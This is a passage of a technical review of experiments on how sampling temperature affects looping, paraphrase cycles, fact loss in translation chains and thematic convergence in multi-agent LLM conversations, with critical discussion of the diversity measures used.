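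Roush and colleagues tested this by always keeping at least the two likeliest tokens. On eight of the models, this reduced top-nσ's loop rate at T = 2 from 75% to 2%, while the average grade hardly changed (3.2 out of 10 without the extra token, 3.3 with it). At T = 1 the extra token made little difference, since a second choice with a probability of one in a million is almost never sampled. This is good evidence that a large part of the looping is a low-entropy decoding effect, because a real choice between two likely tokens removed it without filling the text with noise. The low grades suggest that these models have trouble sustaining 16,000 tokens of fiction under any sampling rule.

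Raising the temperature only after choosing which tokens to keep also limits the damage from high temperatures. When the tokens were chosen at T = 1, min-p texts earned an average grade of 4.6 even at a final temperature of T = 3, compared with 1.1 in the usual order. Top-p texts improved less, reaching 2.7 at T = 2. At steps where the model is uncertain, top-p already keeps many unlikely tokens at T = 1.

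The same settings can also affect models differently. At T = 1.5, top-p 0.9 kept a median of one token per step for Gemma-4-31B, Google's open-weight model, but at least 28,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a limit built into Gemma's logits keeps its probabilities concentrated, though they did not test this. Longer preceding text also raises token entropy in some models and lowers it in others. Roush and colleagues had several models continue novels from different points and measured the entropy at T = 1. When the preceding text increased from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, entropy fell from 2.91 to 1.66 nats for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 1.16 to 1.44 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

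Forcing a model to continue past its normal stopping point is an artificial test. In another experiment, Roush and colleagues let the models stop when they produced an ending, and a program replied "Continue." Of their tests, this is the closest to a dialogue, although the partner always sends the same message. At T = 1, 50% of the texts under top-p ended in a loop, 64% under min-p and 39% under top-nσ. The rate was 88% under greedy decoding and 4% when sampling from the full vocabulary. Breaking a text into turns seems to interrupt many loops, so the rates for forced texts probably overstate how often loops will occur in conversation.

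A repetition penalty is another possible remedy. Roush and colleagues tried one called DRY ("don't repeat yourself"). At T = 1 it reduced the loop rate from 95–100% to 27–38%, depending on the sampling rule, but the average grade changed by no more than 0.2 points. The penalty changed the wording without improving the text, and it might similarly stop a dialogue from repeating itself verbatim while the subject stays the same.

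### Sameness across separate answers

Two answers can have the same content without sharing a sentence. Suppose an answer can begin with any of 100 equally likely tokens, and 90 of them lead to an answer about consciousness. Token entropy is high at this step (6.6 bits), so decoding is far from greedy. Yet 90% of answers will be about consciousness at any temperature above 0, because temperature has no effect on equally likely tokens. This similarity comes from the model's probabilities, and changing the decoding settings can't remove it.

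Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, found that outputs were markedly similar at T = 1. The study compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the chat version was also trained with rewards for answers people prefer. Each version wrote 200 completions of "Grace Hopper was", a phrase about the computer programming pioneer.

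When a program compared the completions by meaning, the chat version's formed distinct clusters, while the base version's were spread out. Mohammadi also pushed the chat version away from its usual completion partway through, and it returned to that completion. He therefore compares the clusters to attractors. In a separate test, with a prompt about a company's chief executive, the chat version had lower token entropy than the base version.

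Both versions ran at T = 1, so the difference between them must come from training. A lower temperature would also reduce token entropy, so the chat version might simply behave like the base version at a lower temperature. Comparing it with the base version at several lower temperatures would help test this. The Grace Hopper test also used the chat version in an unusual way, to continue a bare phrase rather than reply to a user.

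In *The Flow of LLM-Generated Poetry*, Ferreira, Alves and colleagues varied the temperature directly. They asked each of four models for sonnets about 15 athletes, musicians and cities, ten per subject at T = 0 and ten at T = 0.8, for a total of 1,200. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, then assigned each line to one of five categories, such as describing a place, expressing a feeling or using a metaphor.

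The mix of categories barely changed with temperature. In GPT-4o's poems about cities, for example, descriptions of places made up 39.4% of lines at T = 0 and 40.4% at T = 0.8. Across all models and subject types, the largest change in any category was 7 percentage points, and every other change was below 5. Differences between models were much larger. Feelings made up more than 61% of the lines about musicians by Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, but no more than about 24% of those by the other three.

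The individual poems became more varied. Ferreira and colleagues measured how similar in meaning poems about the same subject were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.82 for Gemma-3-27B, which had written exactly the same poem ten times at T = 0, and from 0.87 to 0.76 for GPT-4o. The order of the categories also varied more, particularly in the Gemma poems. Gemma-3-27B used 137 different transitions from one line to the next at T = 0 and 300 at T = 0.8.

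Part of that increase arises because duplicate poems add no new transitions, so 15 distinct sonnets could have produced at most 225. GPT-4o, which already varied its poems at T = 0, rose only from 278 to 299. The comparison provides little evidence about whether temperature changes a model's choice of subject, because the prompt named the subject. It does show that the kinds of things a model writes about a given subject can stay almost constant while their arrangement varies. Whether this holds above T = 1 is unknown because the study did not test higher temperatures.

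### What to expect once outputs are fed back

Feeding outputs back should make verbatim loops more likely at low temperatures. Since the two models share a conversation, a farewell that one model repeats could also make the other more likely to repeat it. It is uncertain how strong this effect is across messages, because Xu and colleagues measured self-reinforcement in continuous text without "user" and "assistant" labels, and the "Continue." experiment suggests that turns interrupt loops. Still, if low-entropy decoding causes the loops, they should become much rarer as T rises from 0 to 1, at least when the sampling rule leaves more than one token to choose from. Above T = 1, top-p sampling may produce noise instead of loops, and the other model would then have to respond to it.

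The single-output evidence suggests that temperature affects themes less than wording. Conversations at T = 0.8 should differ more in wording and order than conversations at T = 0, but they may still turn to much the same subjects. Feedback could also strengthen a preference that looks unimportant in a single answer. Suppose each reply independently moves the conversation one step towards a theme with probability 0.6 and one step away with probability 0.4. After 50 replies, about 90% of conversations would be closer to the theme than when they started. The sonnets and the Grace Hopper completions could not show this accumulation, because every answer started afresh from the same prompt.

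## Experiments that feed a model's output back to it in a fixed task

The simplest way to let a model's small preference build up is to give the model its own last answer and repeat the same instruction. The model receives only the instruction and the latest text, so earlier answers can affect the next one only through that text. Because the task never changes, an experimenter who raises the temperature can attribute a different outcome to the added randomness more safely than in an open-ended conversation.

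### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text and then to keep paraphrasing their own output, for 15 rounds in all. Although a sentence can be paraphrased in many ways, the chains soon settled into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one two steps earlier. For example, when GPT-4o-mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, it called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

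The measure of this pattern starts from the edit distance d, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and rescales the count to lie between 0 and 1. For a chain of M texts, the 2-periodicity degree is

τ = 1 − [1 / (M − 2)] × Σ d(T_i, T_{i−2}), summed from i = 3 to M

A perfect two-step cycle has τ = 1. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A chain that repeated a single text would also score 1, so τ alone can't identify a cycle. Wang and colleagues also compared every version with every other and found that the odd-numbered versions formed one cluster and the even-numbered versions another.

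The cycle arises without copying from earlier rounds, because they are not in the model's input. It needs only two wordings that are each the model's most likely paraphrase of the other. The cycle's length depends on the instruction. In a variant, Wang and colleagues showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and required a text that differed from both, and the cycle grew to three steps.

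GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased paragraphs at temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The versions differed more as the temperature rose, but the two-step cycle remained at all four settings. Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. The cycle also persisted when the program picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when it alternated between four models. A longer prompt requiring varied vocabulary and sentence structure reduced τ from 0.80 to 0.67, but versions two steps apart still differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Editing 5% of the text after each round had a similar effect if the edits swapped words (τ fell from 0.77 to 0.62), but replacing words with synonyms had little effect (0.73).

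The program's selection rule weakens the temperature result. By default, the program generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one. If the most probable paraphrase came up in only 20% of independent draws at a high temperature, ten draws would still include it at least once 89% of the time, and the program would then choose it. The rule therefore undoes much of the randomness that the temperature adds. When Wang and colleagues chose a candidate at random instead, the periodicity fell and the texts kept most of their meaning. Part of the cycle therefore comes from low-entropy decoding, even in runs at a high temperature.

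A measure that tracks only meaning can also miss a cycle in wording. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrite a sentence about the power of music 50 times at T = 0.8 without changing its meaning. He scored similarity in meaning on a scale calibrated to human judgements. Consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. Tacheny calls this loop contractive because it settles in one region of meaning. Yet from the third rewrite to the thirteenth, the sentences he published alternate without exception between bridging divides and transcending boundaries.

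### The same temperature with a different instruction

Tacheny ran a second loop with the same model, temperature and opening sentence, but instructed the model to summarize the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity between consecutive texts mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the opening sentence was mostly below 0.2. A program for detecting stretches of stable meaning found none. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop converges on a stable meaning or keeps changing.

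This clearly shows that the instruction can matter a great deal when the temperature stays fixed, although it rests on one reported run per prompt. The number of stable regions is less certain, because the program found five, two or one in the rewriting loop depending on how much spread it allowed within a region. Its rule also requires consecutive texts to have a similarity of at least 0.8. A loop that alternated between "music unites people" and "music divides people" might never meet that requirement, so it would look like endless wandering. Comparing each text with the one two steps earlier, as in the paraphrase experiments, would show whether the negation loop was a cycle.

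### Temperature and the loss of the starting text

Temperature has a more visible effect in translation loops. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, repeating the loop 100 times. To measure factual errors, a program split each result into separate claims, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked them against the original text.

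To test temperature, Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back at settings of nearly 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Near 0, accuracy fell slightly in the first two iterations and then stayed level. It fell most steeply at 1, where the texts were still moving away from the originals at the end. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations after fans booed their national anthems. After 100 iterations, the version produced near 0 kept that account intact. At 0.5 the anthems had been "insulted", at 0.75 the anthems themselves were "deemed offensive", and at 1 the text mentioned only unspecified "incidents".

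The stability near temperature 0 resembles the cycles of greedy decoding. A chain can enter such a cycle quickly here because its state is one short text rather than a growing transcript. Each article seems to have settled on its own stable version, so a low temperature kept the articles different from one another.

At higher temperatures, the loss can be too slow to notice in a short run. Wang and colleagues also tested repeated translation between English and Chinese and found τ = 0.87 over 15 rounds, though some of that regularity is inevitable because every second text is in the same language. If each round trip preserved 99% of the facts, the text would barely change each time, but only 37% of the facts would remain after 100 round trips.

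Besides temperature, the choice of language and the prompt affected how fast facts were lost. Translation through Thai lost facts much faster than translation through French, and a prompt with stricter instructions to preserve the meaning slowed the loss. In a chain through four languages with two models, only about 5% of the facts remained after ten iterations. But Mohamed and colleagues measured how much each text had changed from its original. Two articles can both lose their facts without becoming more alike, so these results don't show whether a higher temperature made the articles converge.

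### Attractor strength and position

Finding out where chains are heading requires comparing chains that start in different places. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), an early study, started chains from 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each of six models received an instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next copy of the model then received the output with the same instruction, for 50 steps. The study ran five chains per text, at T = 0.8 and top-p 0.95, and scored every output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

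For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If the next 50 steps follow the same line, and the slope s lies between −1 and 1, repeated application leads to a fixed value:

position = I / (1 − s), strength = 1 − s

For example, suppose positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, has a fitted line with I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The attractor's position is then 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and its strength is 0.6. Every 50 steps, the distance from 0.5 shrinks to 40% of what it was.

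| | Start | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Cheerful text | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Only the first 50 steps come from data, and the rest is extrapolation. Perez and colleagues checked the extrapolation by estimating the positions from the first ten steps, and judged by eye that the estimates matched the outcomes at step 50.

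Attraction was strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. In one GPT-3.5 example, the starting text was a furious message to a former friend about military service in Vietnam. It was still a message ending a friendship after 50 rephrasings, but after 50 continuations it had become a farewell to a dead friend, full of love and gratitude. In a test with Llama3-8B, the instructions ranged from allowing "very minor" changes to allowing "radical" ones. More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length.

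Perez and colleagues, who varied the temperature only for Llama3-8B, found stronger attraction at higher temperatures in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks but not in the continuation task. They suggest that randomness loosens the constraints of a narrow task, whereas an open-ended task has few constraints to loosen. But the continuation task already erased most of the starting text's influence, so there may simply have been less room for temperature to increase the measured strength.

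"Strength" here measures only how little the final score depends on the initial score, not how close together the final scores are. If every chain ended at a random positivity between −1 and 1, the fitted line would be flat and the strength would be 1, even though nothing had converged. A rise in strength with temperature could therefore mean that the influence of the starting text fades faster, as the theory of mixing predicts, without any stronger pull towards a common endpoint.

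The estimated position of the attractor can also be misleading. The distribution of positivity in the Llama3 chains ended up with two peaks. If half the chains finished at −0.9 and half at 0.9 regardless of their starting text, the method would place the attractor at 0, even though no chain finished there.

Randomness at this level also did not prevent collapse. In one Mistral-7B continuation chain about making the board game Xiangqi accessible, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step. By step 45, the text consisted of hashtags and brief descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis, so their estimates for this model and task leave out this convergence in form.

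### Pictures that become generic

The tasks so far fed text back to a language model. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a loop by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau in which one model drew a picture from a prompt, a second model described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), the two models were Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA, and the researchers published the study in the journal *Patterns*.

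The main experiment ran 700 chains of 100 iterations across seven temperature settings, according to the study's summary, which a Hacker News user called bikenaga posted. Bluewin's *Not creative at all* puts the number of starting prompts at 100, which would fit one chain per prompt at each temperature. The final pictures fell into 12 dominant motifs, such as stormy lighthouses, palatial interiors and Gothic cathedrals. One of the prompts described someone alone in nature who finds an old book in a forgotten language.

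The pictures converged at every temperature. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same outcome with four image generators, four describers and longer prompts. Hintze largely attributes the motifs to the training data, because the models learned from the kinds of scenes people like to photograph.

This is the strongest evidence from any of these loops that randomness can leave the endpoints unchanged, because the subject could change freely and the starting prompts differed widely. Still, temperature could affect which of the 12 motifs a prompt leads to. The same prompt might lead to a lighthouse at one setting and a cathedral at another, and both would count as convergence. Image generators also normally start from random noise, so such a loop can be quite random even when the describer's temperature is low.

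In runs of up to 1,000 iterations, the pictures became consistent after about 100 but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred iterations later. Runs of 100 iterations are too short to reveal this metastable behaviour.

### Why the temperature results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about temperature, but they measured different outcomes.

| Task | What the researchers measured | Effect of a higher temperature |
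|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, 15 steps | Similarity to the text two steps earlier | Texts differed more, but the cycle remained |
| Translation through French, 100 steps | Facts kept from the original | More facts lost |
| Rephrasing or taking inspiration, 50 steps | How little the final score depends on the initial one | Stronger measured attraction |
| Continuing a text, 50 steps | The same | No clear increase |
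| Pictures and captions, 100 steps | Motif of the final picture | Same generic motifs |

A single process could produce most of this pattern. Suppose that positivity always moves towards 0.5, and that each step leaves 99% of the remaining distance at a low temperature but only 95% at a high one. After 50 steps, a text that started at −1 would have reached −0.41 at the low temperature and 0.38 at the high one. The measured strength would be 0.39 at the low temperature and 0.92 at the high one. Both texts would eventually approach 0.5, so a long enough run would show no difference between them.

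On this reading, temperature mainly affects how quickly the starting text stops influencing a chain, while the model and the instruction determine where the chain ends. Some of the telephone-game results fit this. Perez and colleagues describe a change in the strength of the attractors as the main visible effect of temperature, whereas a change in training moved the attractors. Models trained to follow instructions tended towards shorter and more difficult texts than the base versions did. But the evidence that temperature affects attractor strength comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. The paraphrase cycle is also a separate phenomenon, because a chain can alternate between two wordings while staying close to its original meaning.

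### What changes when the subject is free

A paraphrasing task does not allow the subject to change, and changes of subject are what matter for thematic convergence. A text about the filibuster has to remain about the filibuster, and repeating the instruction at every step keeps the model on task. The cycles therefore show the model's habits of wording but not which subjects it would choose. The picture loop allows the subject to change, but only to something a caption can describe as a scene, so it could not end in mutual gratitude or a discussion of consciousness.

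These loops also drop the starting text from the input after one step, whereas a dialogue normally keeps its seed prompt for many turns. Keeping the prompt should help a dialogue stay on its original subject, but the transcript also keeps every repetition, which could reinforce a new theme. Fixed-task chains can't show which influence is stronger.

In conversation, the partner's latest message also replaces the fixed instruction. For example, a question prompts the model to answer, and a farewell prompts it to say goodbye too. Changing one instruction made Tacheny's two loops behave very differently, and in a dialogue a single random word choice could change the instruction in a similar way at any turn. Temperature might therefore influence the direction of a conversation more than it influences a paraphrase chain.

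Continuing a text is the closest of these tasks to open conversation, and a higher temperature did not clearly strengthen the attraction in that task. But the scores cover only toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, so two chains could match on all four and still be about different subjects.

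## Experiments that vary temperature in open conversation

A fixed task keeps models close to one subject, so only an open conversation can show whether temperature affects which subjects they end up on. Very few researchers have run such conversations at more than one temperature. Kong, Lai and colleagues ran them at five temperatures from 0 to 2 in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026). They tested thirteen kinds of change, including temperature, to keep conversations varied, and concluded that none reliably worked.

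For temperature, that conclusion is based on two measures of distance between texts. Both can be low when conversations share a theme, but also when conversations never leave their starting point or when the text is gibberish.

### Three agents in an infinite space

Each conversation has three copies of the same model. The prompt gives each agent its name and the names of the others, and invites it to take any action it wants, alone or with others. It also includes the sentence "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." The agents have no topic, role or goal.

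In each round, the program puts the agents in random order and each writes a message. A separate model, the referee, judges whether the message addresses the others. If it does, the other two each write a reaction. A round can contain up to nine messages, or more if the agents form a temporary group chat. The default runs lasted 1,000 rounds and averaged about seven messages per round. The referee's judgements determine who receives a message, but the agents never see those judgements. Each agent sees its instructions, the most recent rounds and some older passages that a search program retrieves.

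By default, the temperature is 0.9 and messages are limited to 200 tokens. For the temperature sweep, Kong and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. They ran each model three times at each of five temperatures (0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0), for a total of 60 runs of 200 rounds. Each round has seven messages, so a run has about 1,400.

### The two measures of diversity

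To compare meanings, the program divides each run into blocks of ten rounds, and an embedding model converts each block's text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. An embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

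If e(i, t) is the embedding of block t in run i, the two measures are:

within-run diversity = 1 − cos(e(i, t), e(i, 1))

cross-run diversity = average of 1 − cos(e(i, t), e(j, t)) over all pairs of runs i and j

Within-run diversity is the distance between a block and the first block of the same conversation. Cross-run diversity compares separate conversations at the same point. For example, if three runs have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, cross-run diversity is 0.3. Kong and colleagues also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words used so far in each conversation.

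### Results from T = 0 to T = 2

Between the two ends of the temperature range, T = 0 and T = 2, the average vocabulary count rose about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, while both measures of semantic diversity fell.

| | T = 0 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, within-run diversity | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4, cross-run diversity | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini, within-run diversity | 0.11 | 0.03 |
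| GPT-4-mini, cross-run diversity | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The results are less uniform across the full sweep. The next table shows each setting's average difference from the default of T = 0.9 over the whole run. An asterisk marks differences that remain statistically significant after Kong and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run, DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
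| Within-run, GPT-4-mini | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Within-run, GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Within-run, Phi-4 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.15* |
| Cross-run, DeepSeek-V3 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Cross-run, GPT-4-mini | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.16* | −0.25* |
| Cross-run, GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Cross-run, Phi-4 | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.26* | −0.34* |

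Kong and colleagues describe the within-run results as roughly an inverted U, with the most movement at intermediate temperatures, but this description is loose at best. Every model's highest value falls at 0.5, 0.9 or 1.2, but only GPT-4-mini's values rise to a single peak and then fall. Phi-4 and Luna both moved further from their starting points at T = 0 than at T = 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 has a dip at 0.9 between two higher values. Only one of the sixteen within-run differences is significant.

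Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 increased within-run diversity by at most 0.03. If low-entropy decoding were keeping these conversations near their starting points, the increase should have been larger. The small effect fits the single-output and fixed-task evidence, in which temperature changed wording more than content.

The effect across runs depends on the model. Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini conversations became much more alike above the default temperature, while Luna and DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant change. Luna is also the only one of the four models missing from the paper's printed examples of garbled text. It may cope well with a high temperature, or the setting may never have taken effect, as with requests to Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter. Luna's vocabulary counts are worth checking, because they should rise steeply if the temperature setting took effect and garbled its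 text.

Kong and colleagues say that the T = 2 result isn't evidence that higher temperatures generally reduce semantic diversity. They suggest that a moderate temperature adds variety while keeping the text coherent enough for the agents to develop an idea over several messages. At T = 0 the model keeps to its most likely continuations, and at T = 2 the conversation loses coherence. They present this as a description of the pattern, not an established mechanism.

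### Why conversations at temperature 0 still differ

Greedy decoding (T = 0) removes random sampling, yet Phi-4's three runs were further apart at T = 0 than at any other temperature. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the agents' names and identifiers, which the program assigns separately for each run. In the printed transcripts, the names are codes such as UQULB and RUMWW. They appear in the prompt, and the agents use them to address each other. Two runs at T = 0 therefore start from slightly different prompts, and each reply can enlarge the difference.

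The names may not be the only cause. The program also randomizes the agents' speaking order, so runs with the same names could still produce different conversations at T = 0. Rounding differences on commercial servers might add to the variation. To isolate the effect of sampling, an experimenter would need to use the same names and speaking orders at every temperature.

Phi-4's results at T = 0 are also evidence against a common endpoint. On average, its conversations were 0.45 apart from each other but only 0.15 from their own first blocks, so each run stayed fairly close to its early messages.

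### What gibberish does to the measures

At T = 2, many messages no longer make sense. One Phi-4 message contains fragments of English, pieces of code and invented words such as "confusepch". A GPT-4-mini message mixes several languages and alphabets. The vocabulary is huge because almost any random combination of letters counts as a new word.

The garbled text may also explain the low semantic diversity. The Phi-4 message comes from the second round, so the text was already garbled in the first block, and the program compares every later block with that one. A within-run diversity of 0.02 then means that late noise resembles early noise, and a cross-run diversity of 0.02 means that noise from one run resembles noise from another.

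Large blocks strengthen this effect. Suppose that the embeddings of garbled messages have something in common, because all the messages look like noise, but otherwise vary at random, so that two messages are 0.7 apart on average. If a block's embedding were the average of 70 such messages, most of the random variation would cancel out. The distance between two blocks would be

1 − 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/70) = 0.03

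This is close to the values at T = 2, although the messages in the example share nothing except being noise. Kong and colleagues embed chunks of up to 25,000 characters instead of single messages, so the calculation shows only that averaging can produce such a result.

Another experiment by Kong and colleagues shows that gibberish can also raise cross-run diversity. They trained Qwen-7B during the conversation with rewards for moving away from earlier messages. Cross-run diversity rose by 0.26, the only significant increase from any of the thirteen kinds of change. But the agents had begun to repeat nonsense that differed from run to run. One run endlessly repeated variants of "next step" in English and Chinese. They therefore don't count this increase as a real improvement. The same reasoning applies to the decrease at T = 2, where the noise happened to be similar in every run.

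DeepSeek-V3's output was more coherent than Phi-4's, at least in the printed example. Its message from round 187 at T = 2 reads like surreal verse, in which one agent "swirls into the resonance-rapture" and others dissolve into syllables. A single message can't establish a theme, but human readers could still look for one in text like this, which they could hardly do with Phi-4's. DeepSeek-V3's within-run diversity was almost the same as at the default temperature.

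The results at T = 1.2 may be more interesting, because the text may still have been coherent. Cross-run diversity fell from about 0.36 to 0.10 for Phi-4 and from about 0.28 to 0.13 for GPT-4-mini. If the text was coherent, more random sampling made separate conversations more alike, whereas a low-entropy decoding effect would do the opposite. If some of the text was already garbled, the fall could be an early sign of what happened at T = 2. Raters who don't know the temperature could settle this by judging whether each passage is coherent before judging what it is about.

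### Staying near the start or arriving at the same place

Using low within-run diversity as the sign of convergence can also miss cases for a simpler reason. Conversations that start on different subjects and converge on one theme would have high within-run diversity, because each ends far from its first block. Cross-run diversity would fall over time as they converged.

| Distance from own start | Distance between runs | Likely interpretation |
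|---|---|---|
| Becomes large | Starts large and shrinks | The conversations arrive at a common theme |
| Stays small | Stays large | Each conversation stays near its own start |
| Stays small | Small from the beginning | The conversations start alike and hardly move, or all are noise |
| Becomes large | Grows | The conversations go separate ways |

Kong and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" for conversations that explore a narrowing range of meanings and remain close to one another. These can include conversations that reach a common theme, but also ones that hardly move. Phi-4 matches the second row of the table at T = 0 and the third row at T = 2.

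The experiment could hardly have produced the first row, because all the runs in a condition start from the same prompt, apart from the agents' names, and so may resemble each other from the outset. An experiment on thematic convergence needs to use prompts on different subjects and compare diversity across runs early and late in the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, vary the subject by having seven models debate 20 controversial topics. They report that a model debating itself settles into behaviour specific to the model and independent of the topic.

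Kong and colleagues found that four models changed in different ways even in the default runs. All four moved towards a more questioning style, but GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, became more detached, while the other three became emotionally warmer.

### A blinded check and its limits

Kong and colleagues tested whether embedding distance matches differences that a reader would notice. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated 200 pairs of blocks from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning. The pairs included 40 from each fifth of the distance distribution. The raters saw only the text, without the distances, the names of the models or the purpose of the study.

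Blocks that were further apart generally got lower similarity ratings. The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites. Separate ratings of whether the blocks had the same main topic gave −0.75 and −0.73. The two raters also largely agreed, so the distances reflect content to a considerable extent.

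But all 200 pairs came from default runs at T = 0.9, so the check doesn't establish what a small distance means when both texts are gibberish, which is the case that matters for the result at T = 2.

It also provides little evidence about how a conversation changes as it goes on. The blocks came from 15 runs by five models and were paired without regard to run, so about 80% of the 200 pairs should combine two different models, and only about 13 pairs should come from the same run. A correlation based mainly on differences between models may not hold for the much smaller differences between early and late blocks of a single conversation.

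### Three runs per setting

With three runs, one unusual conversation can determine the result. If two runs are 0.1 apart and the third is 0.5 from both, cross-run diversity is 0.37, compared with 0.1 without the third run. The statistical analysis also treats the three pairs as independent, but they are not, because each run belongs to two of them.

The uncertainty is large even on the paper's own figures. For Phi-4 at T = 0.5, the estimated change in cross-run diversity is +0.01, with a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to +0.30. The default value is about 0.36, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of most of the diversity to a near doubling. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that temperature makes no difference.

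Unrepresentative default runs could also distort several comparisons at once. For Phi-4, five changes with little in common all lowered cross-run diversity by between 0.19 and 0.22: a longer token limit, a different description of the setting, distinct personalities, structured roles and two extra agents. If they were all compared with the same three default runs, and those runs were unusually different from each other, almost any change would seem to make conversations more alike. This could also account for part of the fall at T = 1.2, but not for the fall at T = 2 to 0.02, which is close to the lowest possible value.

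### Longer messages, avoidance decoding and a single agent

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues raised the limit on each message from 200 to 1,500 tokens. A short limit might cause repetition by cutting off messages before they develop an idea. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) raises this possibility about its own conversations between two models, many of which became repetitive under a 50-token limit that left sentences unfinished.

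The longer limit had no significant effect on within-run diversity in any of the four models. Cross-run diversity fell by 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.10 for Luna and 0.20 for Phi-4, and hardly changed for GPT-4-mini. These results give no sign that the 200-token limit caused the sameness, but they don't rule out an effect at 50 tokens.

Part of the fall may come from the measure, because longer blocks average over more text. Length clearly affected a separate comparison that Kong and colleagues made with Reddit discussions. The models' messages stayed closer to the opening message than people's did, but the gap shrank from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25 after adjusting for message length.

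A second experiment changed the rule for choosing tokens. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called history-conditioned avoidance decoding, which works as follows:

1. At each step, the program takes between 5 and 15 of the model's likeliest tokens, with more candidates when the model is less certain.
2. It adds each candidate to the message written so far and compares the result with up to six messages from the previous three rounds.
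3. It gives the candidate a score of (1 − α) × probability − α × similarity, where α is larger when the model is less certain.
4. It chooses the candidate with the highest score.

The agents used a wider range of words than under standard decoding, but their conversations were no more diverse in meaning. Within-run diversity was 0.11, compared with 0.14, and cross-run diversity fell by about half, from 0.21 to 0.11. Similarly, in the experiments on single texts, the repetition penalty broke up loops without improving the writing.

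However, the method both penalizes similarity to recent messages and replaces random sampling with a fixed choice of the highest score, so the loss of randomness could explain the lower cross-run diversity. Comparing it with greedy decoding without the penalty would separate the two effects. The penalty also covers only three rounds, so the agents could return to a subject from four or more rounds earlier without being penalized.

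In the third experiment, a single agent continued alone. The prompt no longer mentioned other agents, but the agent kept its memory of what it had written. As in the group conversations, the text moved away from its starting point at first and then slowed down. Within-run diversity did not differ significantly from the three-agent runs for any of the four models. Cross-run diversity was lower by 0.28 for Phi-4 and 0.12 for Luna, and did not change significantly for the other two.

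This pattern therefore doesn't require a partner, which makes mutual agreement a less likely explanation. A lone agent writes only ten messages in ten rounds, whereas three agents write about 70. That difference in length affects the vocabulary counts but is unlikely to explain the lower cross-run diversity, since shorter blocks should tend to increase distances. The result also doesn't extend to every form of convergence. For example, a long exchange of thanks between two Claude models may well depend on each model having a partner to respond to.

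### Other temperature experiments

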